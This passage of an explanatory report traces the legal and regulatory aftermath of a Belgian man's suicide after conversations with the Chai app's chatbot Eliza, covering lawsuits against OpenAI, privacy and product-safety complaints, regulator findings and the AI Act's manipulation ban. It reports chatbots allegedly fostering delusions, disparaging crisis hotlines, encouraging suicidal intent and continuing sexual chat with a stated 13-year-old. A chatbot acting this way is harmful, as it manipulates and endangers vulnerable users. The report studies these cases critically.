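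Other families have since sued. Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. According to the AI Incident Database, she alleges that ChatGPT imitated a friend or therapist and criticised crisis hotlines. The family of Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old from Alabama, alleges that long conversations with ChatGPT fostered delusions and that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety. OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Contributed to Alabama Woman's Suicide* (2026) describes these claims as allegations in its summary, but its AI-generated classification treats ChatGPT's use as having "directly led" to the harm. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths.

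Some of the conversations in the newer cases resemble Pierre's. 404 Media published messages between ChatGPT and Austin Gordon, whose death also led to a lawsuit. When Gordon confided in the chatbot about a break-up in 2025, it replied, "You can keep talking to me, no matter what you do. I promise". A reader who knows that exchange could easily assume that Eliza's promise to stay with Pierre forever also came from ChatGPT.

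The Raine and Madison suits concern GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024, more than a year after Pierre died. Verdicts in those suits would have no bearing on which app he used.

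## What officials and regulators did

According to The Brussels Times, Michel, the state secretary for digitalisation, spoke with Pierre's family in the week before La Libre reported Pierre's death. He could therefore learn what had happened from them rather than from the newspaper's standfirst, but nobody has published what they told him about the software.

Michel called the death a serious precedent and said the immediate task was to establish who bore responsibility. In the statement La Libre quoted, he added that "content publishers" could not use technology to escape their responsibility. The term fits a chatbot badly because a newspaper chooses the words it prints, whereas Eliza's replies were composed by software that several parties had shaped. Michel named none of those parties. The only product he mentioned in his reported remarks was ChatGPT, which he said, in the fuller version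 of the quotation, was the reason the public had discovered AI.

Michel also set up a working group to study the draft AI Act, the EU's planned law on artificial intelligence, and propose changes. The draft sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few uses, imposed strict duties on a list of "high-risk" uses that included hiring and policing, and placed few requirements on most other systems. Michel wanted a higher risk level for some applications.

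The group's proposals do not appear to be public, so its influence is hard to judge. Michel was well placed to press them, because Belgium held the presidency of the EU's Council in the first half of 2024 and he represented it when ministers gave the Act their final approval that May. But negotiators had already settled the main terms in December 2023. Although the group may have asked for a higher risk level for products like Eliza, the final law does not list companion chatbots as high-risk. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, notes that the vast majority of consumer AI systems fall outside the high-risk categories.

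### The academics' letter and two unrelated events

About fifty academics in Belgium responded to the death that week with an open letter, *We are not ready for manipulative AI*. Dewitte and De Ketelaere, who had both spoken to the press about Pierre's chats, helped write it. The academics argued that people can form an emotional bond with a chatbot that imitates a human, even when they know it is software. Pierre's case fits this, since he had told Claire that Eliza was a chatbot. According to Lovens, the signatories asked EU governments and members of the European Parliament to strengthen the AI Act's protection against such risks.

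Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced its block on ChatGPT on the Friday of that week, for reasons unrelated to Pierre's death. It cited a data breach on 20 March that involved users' conversations and payment details. It also said OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no legal basis for gathering personal data in bulk to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had 20 days to respond or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Garante soon lifted the block after OpenAI promised more privacy controls, according to Dewitte's *The risks of AI companion chatbots*.

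In early February, the Garante had already acted against Replika, a chatbot much more like Eliza. That decision concerned risks to minors and vulnerable people, but it came before La Libre's story.

The other event was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Elon Musk and more than a thousand others signed the letter, which asked for a six-month pause in work on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. It is dated 22 March, six days before La Libre's story, so the newspaper's report can't have prompted it. A pause would not have affected Eliza, because its model, GPT-J, was far less capable than GPT-4. According to The Decoder, the letter had no impact on the pace of the industry.

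### The complaints against Chai

Dewitte and De Ketelaere took the first formal step against the company that made Eliza when they complained to Belgium's data protection authority on 15 April 2023. A second complaint went to the economy ministry on 3 June. Their group, the Safe AI Companion Collective, publicised both in August.

Dewitte explained that the group used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, because it already applied, while the AI Act was unfinished. He wrote that the group chose Chai over its competitors because Chai left part of the work on chatbot safety to outside developers and rewarded them for engagement.

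The GDPR requires companies to assess the risks that their use of personal data creates for people, including physical harm. Dewitte and De Ketelaere (2023) argued in *Complaint against Chai Research Corp* that Chai appeared to have made no such assessment and had added only a one-off, apparently ineffective fix after the suicide.

Most of their other points would stand even if Pierre had never used the app:

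- Chai's privacy policy did not say that the company processed the content of conversations. It listed several possible legal grounds for using data without matching them to particular uses, and used words such as "may" 68 times.
- Both app stores restricted Chai to people over 17, but the app did not verify ages. Rialan had told a newspaper in 2022 that the audience was "mostly teenagers". In one test, a chatbot continued a sexual conversation after the user gave an age of 13.
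- The complainants recorded the app's network traffic on an iPhone and found advertising trackers. Some requests contained the phone's exact location, its battery level and a unique advertising identifier.

They asked the authority to investigate, to restrict Chai's use of personal data at least temporarily, and to impose a fine. Since the app can't work without processing users' messages, a full restriction would in effect have closed it in Belgium.

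Dewitte and De Ketelaere correctly identified GPT-J, but they had weak grounds for suggesting that EleutherAI might be handling Chai users' data and even using it to refine its model. Anyone could download GPT-J and run it without sending EleutherAI anything, and there is no public evidence that Chai shared conversations with EleutherAI. The complainants acknowledged that they could not check the technical arrangements. They also said that the complaint was not directed against EleutherAI and that Chai had to comply with the GDPR in any case.

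They mentioned ChatGPT as a legal precedent. The Garante had just objected to OpenAI's mass collection of training data, and they thought the same objection applied to GPT-J.

The second complaint relied mainly on product-safety law, which requires companies to make sure their products and services are reasonably safe in foreseeable use. No technical standard for chatbot safety existed, so *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023) drew on the European Commission's guidelines on dangerous consumer products and on trustworthy AI. It accused Chai of presenting its chatbots as friends without adequate warnings about what they might write.

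This law suits the case better than privacy law, because a product can be unsafe even if nobody can prove it caused a particular death. The complaint nevertheless states as fact that the chatbot "contributed to a suicide", which goes beyond the public evidence. The ministry does not appear to have published a response.

### The Belgian investigation

The Washington Post reported that Dewitte's complaint led to the Belgian investigation of Chai that began in July 2024. He and De Ketelaere had written to the data protection authority fifteen months earlier. The newspaper did not name the investigating authority, and it mistakenly described Pierre as Dutch.

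There appears to be no public decision against Chai, but the *Rapport annuel 2025* of Belgium's data protection authority (Autorité de protection des données) may describe the outcome without naming the company. It says inspectors looked into a mobile chat app that used large language models and persuaded the American company responsible for it to make privacy changes and appoint a permanent representative in the EU.

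That description fits Chai. The company has also replaced the privacy policy it had when the Mozilla Foundation reviewed the app in February 2024, which dated from March 2021. The current policy (Chai Research, 2026), last updated in July, mentions the GDPR. But other American chatbot companies would fit the description too, and companies rewrite privacy policies for many reasons. It is reasonable to guess that the unnamed company was Chai, but this evidence doesn't confirm it.

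Procedures at the Autorité de protection des données could explain the lack of news. Its inspectors work in secret, and they often close a case if the company cooperates and fixes the problem. The authority also describes cases against companies outside the EU as complex, expensive and sometimes unlikely to succeed. Its inspectors imposed no provisional measures in 2025, so Chai faced no temporary restriction from them that year. Even if the unnamed app was Chai's, the reported changes concerned privacy, and the authority did not mention any new protection for suicidal users.

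### Action in other countries

In a September 2024 magazine column, Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, described creating a companion on Chai. He wrote that when he told it he was tired of living, it encouraged suicidal intent. He asked whether such services should remain accessible in Italy, but the column was not an official decision.

US senators Alex Padilla and Peter Welch wrote to Beauchamp, Chai's chief executive, on 2 April 2025 to ask what the company was doing to protect minors (US Senate, 2025). The letter opened with recent reports of self-harm, including the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. Because it focused on young users, the death of Pierre, a man in his thirties, is unlikely to have prompted it. The senators also wrote to the makers of Character.ai and Replika. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general warned Chai and ten other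 AI companies that they would be held responsible if they knowingly harmed children.

On 16 October 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent legal notices to Chai and three other AI companion services, asking how they had protected children from July to September. eSafety said companies that failed to comply risked penalties of up to A$825,000 a day.

The regulator eSafety published Chai's answers in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* on 23 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Chai Research* (2026). When Chai flagged a user's message as inappropriate, it switched to a different model that told the user so. It did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. It also failed to check the replies from all its models for harmful content.

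These answers seem inconsistent with the warning feature that Chai's founders had announced in March 2023. Chai may have removed the feature, or it may not have worked in these situations. Either way, a suicidal user who was told only that their message was inappropriate could have felt rebuffed.

Chai confirmed 28 user reports about self-harm worldwide in those three months, compared with 642 at Character.ai. The low figure is little reassurance, because a person absorbed in a conversation, as Pierre was, may never think to report it.

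Chai has stopped offering free chats in Australia since receiving the notice, which eSafety listed as a positive development. The notice may not be the only reason, because Chai's founder cited rising computing costs when the company restricted free access in several countries in early 2026. Chai also told eSafety that it had begun, or intended, to redirect messages linked to certain harms in real time, which would be more relevant to a case like Pierre's than a subscription fee. eSafety did not mention the Belgian case when it announced the notices or summarised the findings.

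### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025, two years after Pierre's conversations with Eliza. It therefore can't be used to judge what Chai did then, but it covers companion apps offered in the EU today, including those of American companies. Under Article 5(1)(a), an authority would have to show that:

- a company placed an AI system on the EU market, put it into service or used it;
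- the system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- those techniques aimed to distort a person's behaviour materially, or had that effect, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, and so led to a decision the person would not otherwise have made;
- this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

Under the European Commission's guidelines on the ban, published in February 2025, all these conditions must be met, and there must be a plausible causal link between the techniques, the change in behaviour and the harm. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means.

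In a case like Pierre's, an authority could easily establish the company's presence on the market and the seriousness of the harm, but it would be harder to show that the chatbot used a prohibited technique. Eliza's flattery and declarations of love were visible to Pierre, who knew that he was talking to a program. Chai could also argue that people come to a role-playing app for emotional language. But under the guidelines, a system can be manipulative even if nobody designed it to be, for example because it learned manipulation from its training data or from human feedback. An authority could therefore investigate Chai's fiction-trained model and engagement tests, though it would still have to show that the result was manipulation and not just an engaging character.

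Causation would be the other main difficulty. The test is whether the person would have decided differently without the manipulation, and the public evidence does not settle this for Pierre. His widow's testimony and the full logs might be enough to establish a plausible link, which is easier to show than certainty. Chai could respond that he was already seriously distressed. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, make some allowance for outside factors that a company could not reasonably foresee or control. But that defence would be weak for a chatbot that greeted users by asking what was weighing on their minds, since its maker should expect some of them to be in distress.

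Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. A long-term mental illness could count as a disability, but no diagnosis of Pierre is public. Loneliness or fear of climate change would probably not qualify on its own.

Companies that break either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rules on fines took effect in August 2025. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have published a decision applying the bans to a companion app. The Act also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. That requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but it would have made little difference to Pierre, who already knew he was talking to an AI.

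The ban on manipulation became broader after his death. The Commission's original proposal in 2021 covered subliminal techniques and the exploitation of certain vulnerable groups. In June 2023, less than three months after the academics' letter, the European Parliament voted to add purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the final law kept this addition. The Belgian case may have contributed to the change, but the timing is weak evidence of that because critics had attacked the narrow wording well before the case became public.

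### Whether the wrong name changed any measure

There is no evidence that the false reports about ChatGPT changed any official measure, and no complaint or inquiry appears to have blamed OpenAI for Pierre's death. The complainants in Belgium named Chai from the start, and the Garante blocked ChatGPT for other reasons.

The influence of the false attribution is hardest to rule out for Michel's working group, because the group's proposals are not public. But Michel had spoken with the family, and their adviser De Ketelaere knew that the chatbot was not ChatGPT. The error may still have had an indirect effect by making politicians pay more attention to the case, though this effect is hard to separate from the attention ChatGPT was already getting.
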